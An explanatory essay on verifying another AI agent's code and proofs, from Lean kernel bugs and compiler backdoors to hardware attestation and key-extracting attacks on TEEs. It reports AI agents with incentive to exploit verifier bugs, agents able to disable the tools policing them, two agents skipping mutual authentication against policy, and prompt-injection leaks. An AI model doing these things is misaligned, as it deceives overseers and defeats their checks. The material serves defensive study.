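Lean's users could already guard against kernel bugs by checking important proofs again with a separately written kernel. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, a different programming language. It did not have the bug that Kumar used, but a week-old copy also accepted his disproof.

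That copy had an unrelated bug in how it checked the type name in one kind of expression. Kumar's proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in a place that Lean's kernel didn't check. About a week before Gopinathan's report, Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug and Bailey's project had fixed it, so a current copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model he used had seen Chen's report.

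Two checkers help against accidents, since an honest mistake is unlikely to hit a fault in each of them. They help less against an adversary, because B's owner can look for a different fault in each checker and write one proof that exploits both. This is still more work than finding a single fault, and de Moura concludes that independent checking works, provided that people keep every checker up to date. But finding faults is now easier than it used to be. Three days before Kumar's disproof appeared, the Lean team had fixed another kernel bug. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records that Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug could be exploited only if the malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel. In 2026, people working with an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also found bugs in the kernel of Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called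 Coq.

Checkers can also share a fault when one copies part of another. A third Lean kernel, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, did have Kumar's bug because Carneiro had ported that part from the official kernel.

Second checkers now look more useful than Paulson suggests. He has worked on proof assistants since the 1980s and is sceptical of second checkers altogether. On 30 July he wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's own kernel. After Kumar's disproof, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean team search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. They found several more mistakes, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* likewise lists kernel bugs that would have let false proofs through Lean's recommended procedure for untrusted proofs unless the user also ran an external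 checker. These bugs were found by deliberate searches, as an adversary would find them.

Paulson's other criticism, that Lean's kernel does too much, is harder to answer. In the proof assistants he prefers, such as HOL Light, the kernel contains a few basic rules, and the developers use them to construct inductive types outside the kernel. A mistake in the construction might make it fail, but can't produce a proof of a falsehood. Paulson admits that the construction is tedious and can see why Lean's designers put inductive types into the kernel instead.

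### Kernels with proofs of their own

Lean's developers have responded mainly by adding kernels. Lean FRO's published plans for September 2026 to February 2027 include making external checking a routine step for every user, and part of this is already done. Version 4.35.0 comes with four additional kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

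One of the four, con-leche, has a proof of its own consistency. Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory that makes them all true. No interpretation makes `False` true, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. This rules out the kind of programming mistake that Kumar exploited. Con-leche also checks all of Mathlib in only about 100 seconds with eight threads.

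The proof relies on two assumptions that con-leche can't establish. The first is that the set theory is consistent, much as PA+1 has to assume that PA is. The second is that the official Lean kernel checked the proof correctly, since a bug there could in principle have let a faulty consistency proof through. Other kernels can recheck the proof, which makes this unlikely, but they might have bugs too.

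Tests can partly show how much the kernels' mistakes differ. Lean FRO's *Lean Kernel Arena* tests checkers on 97 invalid proofs, and in late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers, some of them variants of each other. Twenty-seven, including the official kernel, accepted none of the invalid proofs. Of the other nine, six accepted the same one. Two pairs among those six each look like variants of a single program, but that still leaves four projects that went wrong in the same place, probably because it is hard to get right. Even a checker that rejects all 97 proofs may have other flaws, since the test files can only cover mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

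A correct kernel also needs a correct compiler, which turns source code into machine code, and correct library routines to run alongside it. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits showed Lean approving a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces this to a low-level function for cutting up strings of text, which the developers have since patched, and states that the kernel's logic was not at fault.

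Lean's fourth additional kernel, con-ron, addresses this layer. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. If Lean's compiler has a bug that corrupts con-leche, Rust's compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug, so a proof that passes both kernels is safe from most accidental bugs of this sort, though not necessarily from a compiler that somebody has corrupted on purpose.

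### Clean source, dishonest compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described this attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The attack exploits the fact that compilers are often written in the language they compile, so each version compiles the next.

1. Thompson changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds code that accepts a secret password. At this point anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the change.
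2. He adds another change. Whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. He compiles this source once, installs the resulting program as the official compiler, and puts the original, clean source back.

From then on, anyone who compiles the clean source gets a compiler that still contains both changes, and every login program it compiles will accept the password. No source file contains either change. The changes survive by reproducing themselves, using the same kind of self-description that lets CliqueBot contain its own text.

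A corrupted compiler could also target a proof checker. It could recognise the kernel's source and add an instruction to accept any proof that begins with a certain string. Even if A read every line of the kernel, or proved the kernel correct, A could still be running a program that lets B's owner prove anything. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* points out that verification tools often have this problem, because they are unverified or were compiled by an unverified compiler.

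### Compiling twice

David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, a test for Thompson's attack, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. Let X be the compiler program that A suspects, and s the source code that X supposedly came from. The test needs a second compiler T, preferably written by different people.

1. Compile s with T, and call the result X₁. Its machine code will look quite different from X, because T translates in its own way. But if T works properly, X₁ behaves as s prescribes.
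2. Compile s again, this time with X₁, and call the result X₂.
3. Compare X₂ with X, byte for byte.

To see why this works, we can treat the compiler that s describes as a function f that takes source code and returns machine code. If X has not been tampered with, it is what this compiler produces from its own source, so X = f(s). X₁ also computes f, even if its machine code differs from X's, so X₂ = f(s) too and must be identical to X. Thompson's compiler contains instructions that f(s) does not, so it does not match X₂.

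T can have bugs, and even backdoors, as long as none of them affects how it compiles s. A T that carries a matching trap would defeat the test, so an attacker now has to corrupt two compilers in a coordinated way. This is similar to the situation with Lean's kernel and nanoda, but here the attacker must have corrupted T before A picked it, and A can repeat the test with a third compiler.

The test also requires the compiler to be deterministic, because a timestamp in the output would make an uncorrupted X fail, and the computer to run the steps and compare the files correctly. A match shows only that X corresponds to s. A backdoor written into s would still pass, so someone has to read the source. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under its assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the large, widely used C compiler GCC and a small Lisp compiler that had been deliberately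 corrupted. The test exposed the corruption in the Lisp compiler.

### Starting from 357 bytes

Diverse double-compiling requires A to get T from somewhere. A could instead build a compiler from only source code and a starting program small enough for a person to check by hand.

In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, a free-software system, completed such a chain. It begins with a 357-byte program that does little more than convert pairs of written hexadecimal digits into bytes. Someone with a processor manual can check it instruction by instruction. This program builds a slightly more capable one from readable source, which in turn builds a simple assembler. Later stages produce a small C compiler, then an old version of GCC, and finally a modern one. Thompson's trap has to be in an existing compiler, and this chain doesn't start from one. The final compiler can also serve as T in Wheeler's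 test.

A still has to trust more than the 357 bytes. The Guix build runs on an ordinary Linux system, and a much larger prebuilt program directs the steps, so a corrupted operating system could interfere. Somebody has to read the source code for all the stages, which is far longer than 357 bytes, and the processor has to work as documented.

### Checkers that AI agents wrote and nobody read

Philipp's *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (November 2026) describes an attempt to see how much a project can remove from its trusted computing base when AI agents write all its code and proofs and no human reviews them.

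The project is about solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of conditions. If a solver finds one, anyone can check it. But security analysts often want the answer "unsatisfiable", for instance to show that no sequence of steps leads an attacker to a password, and this answer comes with nothing to inspect. Many program verifiers depend on such answers from a solver called z3, which has had dozens of bugs that made it answer "unsatisfiable" wrongly. An AI agent that is rewarded when the verifier approves has an incentive to find these bugs.

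Philipp's remedy is to demand a certificate, a step-by-step refutation that a small program can check without doing any search. Take four conditions on two true-or-false variables:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate's first step is "x must be true; use conditions 1 and 2." If x were false, condition 1 would force y to be true, and condition 2 would then fail. The second and last step is "Contradiction; use x and conditions 3 and 4." Since x is true, condition 3 forces y to be true, and condition 4 then fails. The checker only has to follow the hints, even if the solver needed hours to find a long certificate.

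For each kind of certificate, the agents wrote a specification and a simple checker in the proof assistant Isabelle, and proved that the checker never accepts a wrong answer. For nearly every kind, other agents then wrote a fast checker in Rust and verified it separately, so a bad certificate has to pass both. The two checkers weren't fully independent, since the agents working in Rust had read the Isabelle version. After review, the system blocked the agents from changing the specifications they were implementing.

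This took the solvers, the agents' honesty and part of the translation from programs to solver queries out of the trusted base. The checkers certified all 3,726 queries from 20 program packages, three of which were the new checkers. Philipp also found faults in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. When he planted defects to test the system, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that checked the agents' work let defects through in six places, which he then fixed. One very mundane fault was in an early version of a checker, which passed verification even though someone had swapped the commands that end the program. It printed "verified" every time it rejected a certificate.

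Philipp lists what the project still trusts: Isabelle's kernel, the compilers for both sets of checkers, the front end of the tool that verified the Rust code, the parsers that read the input files and the code that prints the verdict. The list also includes the tools that police the agents. These run under the agents' own user account, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. Human review of the specifications is on the list too, because blocking changes to a specification doesn't make it correct. Attacks on the hardware, the operating system or the machine that builds the software are out of scope.

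### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, shows how a small change can make a specification wrong. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis wrote a Lean statement that looks like this conjecture for even numbers from 6 upwards, but instead of requiring the two primes to add up to the even number, it requires their sum minus the even number to be zero. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 minus 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the statement for every even number from 6 upwards, although 6 is the only one of the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis tested that they actually add up to. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement is true, but it isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

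B's owner could do the same thing to A without a bug in any kernel. B could send a proof that it "delivers the credits" under a definition of delivery that an empty message satisfies. More kernels or a cleaner compiler won't help. A can protect itself by writing the statement and all its definitions, and accepting only the proof from B. Lean's tool for untrusted proofs, comparator, has the user supply the statement in a separate file and checks that the submitted proof establishes it. A then depends on its owner having written down what a real delivery is.

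## Attesting an AI agent's code from a trusted execution environment

Proofs about B's published program don't help A if B's owner runs a different one. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites similar cases, in which developers impersonated their own "autonomous" agents for financial gain. Hardware attestation is meant to establish which program B runs, using a report on B's machine from a component that B's owner can't rewrite.

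A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) can report which program a machine loaded, but it cannot isolate that program so that the report stays true. Isolation requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor meant to keep the machine's own operator away from the code and data inside it.

### What a TPM records

A computer starts in stages: first the firmware, then the operating system, then programs such as B. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it and sends the hash to the TPM, which keeps it in a register. Software can't write a value of its own choice into this register. It can only extend it:

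new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

Let F, O and P be the hashes of the firmware, the operating system and B's program. After all three have loaded, the register holds hash(hash(hash(0, F), O), P). A different program, or the same programs in a different order, would give a different value. Only a restart clears the register. Malware that loads later can extend it again, but cannot feasibly restore the value for a clean machine.

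A can ask the TPM to sign this value and can compare it with the value for the set-up B claims to have. But the register depends only on what the machine loaded, so if B's owner overwrites the program's instructions in memory after it starts, the register doesn't change and the TPM keeps signing an outdated value. Grigor and colleagues object that this kind of attestation relies on the host to report honestly, and that a malicious host can still substitute programs or forge their outputs.

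A TEE narrows this gap. The processor stops all other software, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that runs several virtual machines on one computer), from reading or changing the protected program's memory. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares the main designs. Intel's SGX protects part of a single application, which keeps the trusted computing base small but makes running a whole agent awkward. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine. An owner can move an existing agent into one almost unchanged, but a fault anywhere in the virtual machine may undo the guarantee.

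None of these three alone covers the graphics processor (GPU), where large models run. Nvidia's H100 can protect data there too, with a reported 4 to 8% loss of throughput, but it still depends on a TEE in the main processor.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose that B's program runs in a TEE and A wants to know which program it is.

1. When B's machine starts the program, the processor measures (hashes) its code and settings, and B's owner can't substitute another value.
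2. A sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. B's program asks the processor for a quote, a signed data structure that contains the measurement, A's nonce and a short piece of data of the program's choosing. The signing key stays inside the hardware.
4. A checks the signature and follows the certificate chain from the signing key to the manufacturer's root key, which A already has on file.
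5. A compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash that the approved program should have.
6. A looks at the data that the program chose. This should be the hash of a public key that the program generated inside the TEE. A uses that key to set up an encrypted channel for the rest of the conversation.

The nonce stops B's owner from swapping the program and replaying an old quote. B's owner could also keep the approved program on one machine just to produce quotes, while a different program on another machine talks to A. Binding the key to the quote prevents this, because only the holder of the private key can read A's messages. A still has to confirm from the approved program's source code that the program never gives the private key away.

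Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested several of these checks. Each quote also depended on a hash of the action the agent reported, so nobody could attach it to a different action. A fresh quote from a machine in the right state passed. When Sokolov changed the measurement that stood for the model, the signature was still valid, but the comparison with the reference value failed. An old quote failed because of its nonce, and a forged action failed because its hash didn't match. The TPM was a software emulator, so the results support the protocol but don't show how secure any real hardware is.

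### Two agents attesting to each other

If A wants to swap its dataset for B's computing credits, B needs the same assurance about A. Each program generates a key pair and sends the other a nonce. Each requests a quote that contains its own measurement, the hash of its own public key and the other's nonce. They exchange quotes, make the checks above and combine their keys into a shared secret. If A runs on an AMD processor and B on an Intel one, each must also trust the manufacturer of the other's processor, which rivals may refuse to do.

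Program games assume that agents know each other's code, and mutual attestation can provide that knowledge. A CliqueBot in a TEE can get its own measurement from the processor and cooperate if the other agent's quote contains the same one. It can't store its own hash, because adding the hash to the program would change the hash. DUPOC needs the opponent's source code, so if agent A runs DUPOC, agent B would send A its source, and A would compile it and check that the resulting program's measurement matches the one in B's quote.

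Ordinary code should make these checks, and a language model shouldn't have any say in whether to make them. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes a test in which agents were supposed to authenticate each other with signed credentials. In one run, the two agents agreed to skip the check in one direction, against their stated policy. The researchers who ran the test thought the models had treated the policy as negotiable.

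In some designs, "mutual attestation" means an exchange of credentials. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes identity cards whose signatures tie an agent to its developer, code package, operator and context. A can learn from a valid card which package B is supposed to run, but would also need a measurement from B's hardware to learn whether B actually runs it.

Two agents that have attested to each other through hardware can then share memory as well as exchange messages. CAEC, a research system by Forough and colleagues for a newer Arm design, lets two protected virtual machines use the same region of memory only after they have attested to each other. Sharing data this way took up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than encrypting it and passing it through ordinary memory.

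Longer chains of agents are an unsolved problem. If A has checked B, and B has checked a third agent C, A may want to rely on C's work without checking C itself. Whether A can do so depends on what B checked and what B was authorized to vouch for. Forough and colleagues find that no current TEE supports this kind of inference, although agents often pass tasks through an orchestrator, several specialists and a series of tool servers.

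### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to check whether an agent runs behind a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs, responses or tool calls for unsafe or false content. This is a narrower question than whether the agent will cooperate. Developers often claim that their agent has a guardrail, but users can't tell whether this is true if the agent runs on the developer's server. Letting users inspect everything would reveal the agent's prompts.

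Jin and colleagues therefore split the software in two. A public wrapper program contains the guardrail and handles all of the agent's input and output. The TEE measures this wrapper at startup. The wrapper then loads the developer's agent, which stays secret and does not affect the measurement. For a user's input x and the response r, the wrapper obtains a signed document that contains the measurement m and a commitment d = hash(x, r).

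The user then checks that the signature traces back to the company that makes the TEE, that the measurement m matches the one the user calculates from the public wrapper, and that d matches the hash of the question sent and the response received. If all three checks succeed, the user knows that this wrapper, with this guardrail, produced r from x. The checks take about five milliseconds, and the user can run them without contacting anyone.

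The researchers built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools, and ran it in Amazon's TEE, Nitro Enclaves. The measurement covers a small Linux kernel, supporting software such as Python, and a start-up script. The script launches a local server that contains the guardrail and is the agent's only route to a language model. To test the checks, the researchers altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the response 100 times, and the checks caught every alteration.

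They also measured how much slower everything became. The two guardrails were Llama Guard 3, which classifies content as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which looks up claims on the web:

| Task | Ordinary server | In the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Response in the Llama Guard test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
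| Response in the Loki test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing the signed document took another 0.1 seconds. The server cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with 1 cent for a typical server without a TEE, mainly because the entire protected system has to fit in memory. These delays are tolerable for a chatbot with human users.

Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should present such a proof as a proof of safety, partly because guardrails make mistakes. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also practise on a copy until the agent produces harmful responses that get through. A financial news agent could then give false advice and attach a valid proof to it.

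The wrapper is another weak point, because a private agent that can run commands inside the TEE may bypass the guardrail after the processor has measured everything. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only prompts and other non-executable material.

The experiment also ran the agent's model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard 3 outside the TEE, and the wrapper reached both over the internet. The proof therefore establishes that the wrapper asked an outside service for a verdict, but not that the service used Llama Guard 3 to reach it. The public code determines which services the wrapper contacts and how, but users must decide whether to trust those services. In the Telegram version, the commitment also leaves out the user's question, so a bare "No" with a valid proof could be the agent's answer to somebody else.

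This construction could still be useful to A if B has a language model negotiate and a short program release the computing credits. The short program would be the wrapper and the model would be the private part, so A would know the rule for releasing the credits without seeing B's prompts. The wrapper would have to hold the only key that can release the credits.

### Systems that measure more of the agent

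Proof-of-Guardrail is designed not to measure the agent itself. By contrast, *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that measures the agent's code, its language model, any fine-tuning add-ons, the policies that limit its actions, the user's input and the result.

Omega runs many agents in one protected virtual machine, because a separate one for each agent takes about 18 seconds to start and a server can hold only around 500. AMD's hardware measures a small monitor program, which runs a virtual TPM that records whatever loads next. The virtual machine also checks the GPU's attestation. When a user sends a nonce, the resulting quote includes the nonce, the hash of the GPU's report and the hash of a fresh public key under one signature. Later reports only need to add measurements of what has changed, such as the latest input and result.

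In this protocol the user challenges the platform, which measures each agent and checks the messages between agents against a policy. Agents on the same machine can therefore rely on the platform they share. Forough and colleagues add that messages between agents include the sender's attested identity, so the recipient can verify a collaborator before working with it.

A learns more from Omega's measurements than from a measurement of a wrapper, provided A knows what the hashes stand for. If B's prompt is secret, A has no reference value to compare its hash against. The hash then shows at most that the prompt hasn't changed since their last meeting, which doesn't help agents that meet only once.

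In other systems, "attestation" involves no special hardware. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) simulates eight organisations whose agents make requests of each other. Before an agent's model runs, a monitor compares the model, a search tool and a hash of the system prompt with the approved versions. Without this check, nothing stopped an attacker from silently replacing the model, because the replacement still did the model's job. The check stopped this attack every time. It also stopped every attempt to tamper with the system prompt, up from 27% without it.

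But the agents, the monitor and all eight organisations ran in a single process. The monitor compared names and hashes directly, and Nguyen and Husain explain that a signature would have added nothing, because no separate, untrusted party produced the measurements. The results show that the comparison works when the measurements are honest, which is exactly what A can't assume about B. (The monitor also identifies the search tool only by its module and function name, so somebody who edited the function but kept the names would presumably get past it.)

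Nguyen and Husain have separately released a software package in which the calling agent's host sends a signed report of the agent's model, tools and prompt. They acknowledge that a compromised host can falsify this report. The package can help an honest company show its partners that nobody has altered its agents, but it doesn't protect A from B's owner, who runs the host.

### What a valid quote leaves open

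Even if A receives a valid quote from a TEE and recognises the measurement, B may still act in a way that A didn't expect, most obviously because of what the measured program loads next. A program that reads its prompt from a file has the same measurement whatever the file contains. Memories from earlier conversations and tools on other servers don't change the measurement either. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) finds a similar gap in all current mechanisms for authenticating agents: they check a credential, such as a token or a certificate, and not the agent's weights, its prompt or the intent behind its next tool call.

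Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest a partial remedy: fix the list of tools when a session starts and include it in the measurement. A would then know that B can't acquire a new tool during the session. They point out that tools that are harmless individually may be dangerous in combination, for instance when an agent uses one to read private files and another to send messages. Measuring each tool separately would not reveal this danger.

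B's state can also change while its code stays the same. Birkholz and colleagues conceded this about attestation in general. TEEs protect a program from the machine's operator but not from its own inputs, and with language models an attacker may only have to send text. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which one malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak sensitive data without the user doing anything. A quote for Copilot's code would have been as valid during the attack as before it.

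The operator can also give the program old data. A TEE usually encrypts what it stores on disk, so B's owner can't read or edit B's saved memory, but may be able to restore last week's copy. If B has since spent its credits, it could restart with a record that it still has them and promise them again. Omega guards against this with a counter that only goes up. Each entry in the agent's memory includes the counter's value, so an old copy can be detected.

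B's owner can also shut B down. Grigor and colleagues exclude this from their guarantees, because a host can always hold back or delay an agent's messages. The exchange between A and B can therefore fail even if both run approved programs in perfect TEEs. Suppose each program releases the goods to its own owner only once it knows that the other owner will get theirs. One program has to send the last message, and the owner of its machine can block it. That owner then gets 5 points and the other gets 0, even though both programs are unmodified. Programs can make this harder by hiding which message is last, but they can't rule it out on their own.

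Lastly, A has to know what the measured program does. A can't learn this from a hash, even if the program is simple and deterministic, unless somebody has examined the program and worked out how it behaves. Kurtz and Krawiecka write that attesting fixed, deterministic code amounts to attesting its behaviour, and that this fails for AI agents because nobody can specify their reasoning in advance. The first claim is too generous because it leaves out the need to examine the program.

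### Reproducible builds and public logs

People examine source code, but a TEE measures the compiled program. To connect the two, A can compile its own copy of the source and compare the hash of the result with the TEE's measurement. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives exactly the same file. Many builds aren't reproducible by default, because compilers and packaging tools insert timestamps, list files in varying order or fetch the latest version of some library. Developers have to remove these differences and pin the version of every tool, as Wheeler's test for corrupted compilers also requires. The user of Proof-of-Guardrail who calculates the expected measurement from the public wrapper depends on the build being reproducible.

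Most users will never compile the code themselves, so they need somebody else to tell them which measurements are good. If they rely on B's developer, the developer could give A the hash of a version made to cheat A and give everyone else the hash of an honest one. A transparency log prevents this. It is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't remove or change any without detection.

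Such logs usually rely on a tree of hashes. The operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. The operator signs and publishes the root. To show that a measurement is in a log of a million entries, the operator has to send A only about 20 hashes, from which A can recompute the root. If the operator altered an old entry, the root would change. An operator could still show A one tree and everyone else another, so the log's users have to compare the roots they receive.

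Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, combines such a log with attestation. It handles AI requests that need a larger model than an iPhone or other Apple device can run. Apple records the measurement of every version of the server software in a public log. Before sending a request, the device checks the servers' attestations and encrypts the request only for servers whose measurements are in the log. An Apple employee who wanted to use modified software to read users' requests would first have to publish that software's measurement.

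Apple publishes compiled software for outsiders to inspect instead of relying on reproducible builds for this. It has committed to releasing every version within 90 days of logging it, along with source code for some security-critical parts and tools for running the software on a researcher's own computer. Outsiders therefore have to inspect most of the system as compiled code, which is slower than reading source. Phones may also accept a version during those 90 days, before any outsider can inspect it. A malicious version could run in that time, although the log makes it hard to hide for long.

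AI agents could use the same method for their models. Otsuka and colleagues mention Sigstore, a public system for signing and logging software, and SLSA, a framework for grading how well a developer has documented how software was produced. Together they can provide verifiable records of a model's training, fine-tuning and deployment. A could use these records to confirm that B's weights are the ones a known laboratory released. Otsuka and colleagues caution that an agent's origin doesn't explain why it acts as it does.

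### What A has to accept

Sokolov writes that hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". A now relies on four things that it can't check using the attestation quote, instead of relying on B's owner.

A relies on the manufacturer's signing keys. Anyone who obtains a certified attestation key can sign a quote with any measurement they like, and A can't tell it from a real one. The manufacturer could also certify a key that isn't inside any chip.

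The chip and its firmware also have to work correctly. If a flaw lets the hypervisor change protected memory, the measurement can be accurate and the quote valid while B runs something else. Real chips have had security flaws. The Foreshadow attack, for example, extracted keys from Intel's SGX by exploiting the way processors execute instructions ahead of time (Forough et al.). Quotes usually include the firmware version, so A can refuse versions with known flaws, but this doesn't protect it from flaws that only an attacker knows about.

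The reference values are reliable only if someone built the program from the source that people examined, and if those people examined it competently. If A relies on a log, it also relies on somebody reading what the log lists. Omega likewise fetches its agents and models from a registry that it simply trusts.

Finally, A relies on custody, meaning who has physical access to the machine. Bodea and colleagues state that Omega doesn't defend against physical attacks. If B runs in a large company's data centre, A can hope that the company keeps B's owner away from the hardware. With Nitro Enclaves, that company is Amazon, which also measures the code and vouches for the signing keys, so Amazon alone can break the guarantee. If B's owner keeps the server at home, the person A distrusts has unlimited time alone with the chip, and researchers showed in 2025 that physical attacks need little equipment.

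## The 2025 attacks that forged hardware attestations

In the autumn of 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University twice extracted the keys that Intel servers use to sign their attestations. B's owner can use such a key to send A a valid quote for the approved program while running a different program on an unprotected machine.

The first attack, WireTap, became public on 30 September. It broke SGX on servers with third-generation Intel Xeon processors, which use older DDR4 memory. The second, TEE.fail, became public on 28 October and works on the newer DDR5 memory. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in their paper *TEE.fail*, report attacks on SGX, TDX and the newest version of AMD's SEV-SNP, and conclude that nearly every server TEE on the market is affected.

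### What the attacks needed and what they produced

Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000, and SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment for WireTap also costs under $1,000. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed a third attack, Battering RAM. Its device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, and can change SGX-protected memory as well as read it.

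*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, gives the most specific figures for how long the attacks take, under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 for TEE.fail. (The post's author works at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that relies on TEEs, and so has a stake in the subject.) Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack, and by any of these figures an attacker needs only one short visit to the machine.

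The attacks require physical access to the server, because someone has to fit a device between a memory module and the server's board. TEE.fail also requires changes to the operating system. These requirements would seriously hinder a burglar but wouldn't hinder B's owner if the server is in the owner's office.

Intel certifies a separate key for each machine, and TEE.fail extracted one from a machine that Intel's checks gave the highest rating, "UpToDate". With that key, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX quote they liked. They achieved less on AMD machines, where they extracted signing keys that a program kept inside a protected virtual machine. This exposes the program's secrets but doesn't by itself let anyone forge AMD's attestation reports.

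### Encryption that repeats itself

A TEE encrypts what it writes to main memory, so a device on the memory connection can read only ciphertext. On current server processors, however, this encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data written to the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*).

An observer who can't decrypt anything can therefore still tell when a value repeats. Suppose a memory location only ever holds "yes" or "no". The observer sees two ciphertexts there, and once they learn which one means "yes", they can read that location from then on. Repetitions like these can leak a program's secret key piece by piece.

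Intel's earlier SGX design for consumer processors avoided this weakness by varying the encryption with every write, so equal data looked different each time. But it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, and Intel wanted up to a terabyte for servers. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption engine in existing processors, so those processors will have the weakness as long as they are in use.

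### Why Nvidia's attestation failed too

Nvidia's GPUs sign their own attestation reports, and the researchers got around them without stealing an Nvidia key. A GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU somewhere is running in its protected mode. To know that B's program uses that GPU, A relies on the TEE in the main processor, which is supposed to check the GPU's report and pass data only to that GPU.

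If the processor's quote is forged, nobody has checked that the GPU's report comes from the same computer. Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own, and passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU workloads outside any TEE. The applications they broke this way included a front end for a language model. The Omega system puts a hash of the GPU's report under the same signature as its other measurements, which would normally reveal a swapped report, but anyone who holds the signing key can sign any hash.

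A could therefore receive a quote listing B's exact weights and a protected GPU from a machine running a different model.

### Why a stolen key is worse than a software bug

A forged quote passes every check in the normal attestation sequence because Intel certified the stolen key used to sign it, and B's owner can fill in A's nonce and the approved program's measurement.

A can refuse quotes from firmware with a known bug, but the stolen key came from a fully updated machine, so A has no newer version to require. Intel can revoke a key's certificate, but only after it learns the key was stolen, and the forged quotes contain no sign of the theft. A stolen key can also sign quotes about programs on any machine, whereas a bug has to be exploitable on the machine where B runs.

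The attack also gets cheaper per exchange the more it is used. In the exchange between A and B, a successful impostor gains 2 points over an honest agent. If a point is worth $10, equipment costing $1,000 pays for itself after 50 exchanges. The impostor can target a different partner each time, because each one receives a quote that passes verification.

The researchers tried forged quotes on blockchain projects, many of which let a stranger's machine join if it presents a valid attestation. According to the Ritual employee, the WireTap team demonstrated its attack against four networks. The team used a forged attestation to join the test network of one of them, Secret Network, and received a secret that the network gives only to attested machines. The TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at the "UpToDate" level on a test network of Automata,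 whose verification software many other projects use.

Chuang and colleagues also attacked BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum and uses TDX to stop its operators from exploiting what they see. They showed that a malicious operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. They attacked a copy that wasn't in production, so no users lost money, but BuilderNet itself handles millions of dollars a month.

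### Physical attacks and the manufacturers' promises

Intel and AMD both replied that they don't promise protection against this. Intel (2025) writes that its memory encryption gives "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers, and cites a 2021 paper in which it had already described this limit. It therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope and that AMD plans no mitigations.

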